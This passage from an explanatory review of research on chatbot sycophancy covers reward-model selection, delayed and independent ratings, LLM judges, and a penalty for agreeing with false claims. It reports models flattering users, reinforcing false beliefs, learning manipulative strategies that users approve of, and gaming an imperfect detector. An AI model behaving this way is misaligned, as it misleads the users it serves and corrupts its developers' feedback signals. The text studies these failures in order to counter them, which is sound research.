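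This is the closest evidence on whether a wider search makes sycophancy worse, but it isn't a test of exploration, because the reward model never changed, no user voted on the chosen answers, and always picking the highest score is exploitation. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that could undermine a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidates barely changed how often such replies appeared, so a wider search doesn't have to cause harm if the reward model is good enough.

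Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this. Their models found harmful strategies through ordinary random sampling, so avoiding deliberate exploration wouldn't protect a developer from them. A direct test would train one model with passive sampling and another with infomax or double Thompson sampling, both on simulated users who sometimes approve of answers that harm them, and compare how much each model benefits those users.

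### Asking again later

Exploration can also reveal that a popular answer is harmful, if the developer finds out what happened afterwards. Suppose a support chatbot can give a reassuring answer, which 90% of users like, or a demanding one, which 70% like. A week later, the problem is solved for 40% of those who got the reassuring answer and 65% of those who got the demanding one. If the chatbot always gives the reassuring answer, the developer can measure only the 40% rate and has nothing to compare it to. If it also gives the demanding answer to some users at random, about 30 follow-up reports on each answer are enough for the difference between the two rates to reach two standard errors. If one user in 20 replies to the follow-up, the chatbot needs to give each answer to about 600 people.

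Liang and colleagues tested a version of this in their shopping simulation by letting the simulated customer learn how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit, and the chatbot learned to tell customers that no television had 8K. The later ratings work because the chatbot can change what customers expect from a television but not the television itself.

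A real company would have to wait for the outcome. Composer can get a new version every five hours, so a one-week follow-up would arrive more than 30 versions later. Liang and colleagues avoid the delay by having a language model predict the outcome. They argue that even imperfect predictions help, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence them. They also report better decisions and higher satisfaction in a study with real participants.

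Later ratings don't help when users never discover the harm. In the Claude data, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up than average, and Sharma and colleagues found that most of these users still held the beliefs. Asking them to rate the conversation again a month later might only confirm that they were pleased. By contrast, users who had acted on the chatbot's words often regretted it, and their conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average.

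For a similar reason, continued use is a poor measure of whether a chatbot benefits its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy increased people's trust in the models. If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, rewarding it for keeping users would encourage more flattery. Whether OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight works therefore depends on how it measures satisfaction.

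### Asking someone else

A developer can have people other than the user check some of the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people judging answers to their own prompts than on ratings from independent raters, because users who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. They don't test this. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits the idea, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

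Independent raters are most useful where users can't judge the answers. For example, a pharmacist could check answers about medicine doses. A random sample of conversations may include few susceptible users, so a developer could add conversations to it in which the new model's replies differ most from the old model's. Reviewers must also be able to stop a release, which the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o couldn't do.

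Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but its instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and with a version that favoured the opposite value. For all 20 values, the rate of inappropriate agreement was higher with the original instructions, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% with the opposite versions. For 20 values picked at random, the rate was higher with the original instructions for some values and lower for others.

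Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common than they were in the original model. If every agreeing answer scored 1 higher than every correction, the penalty would be 1. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false claim, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.
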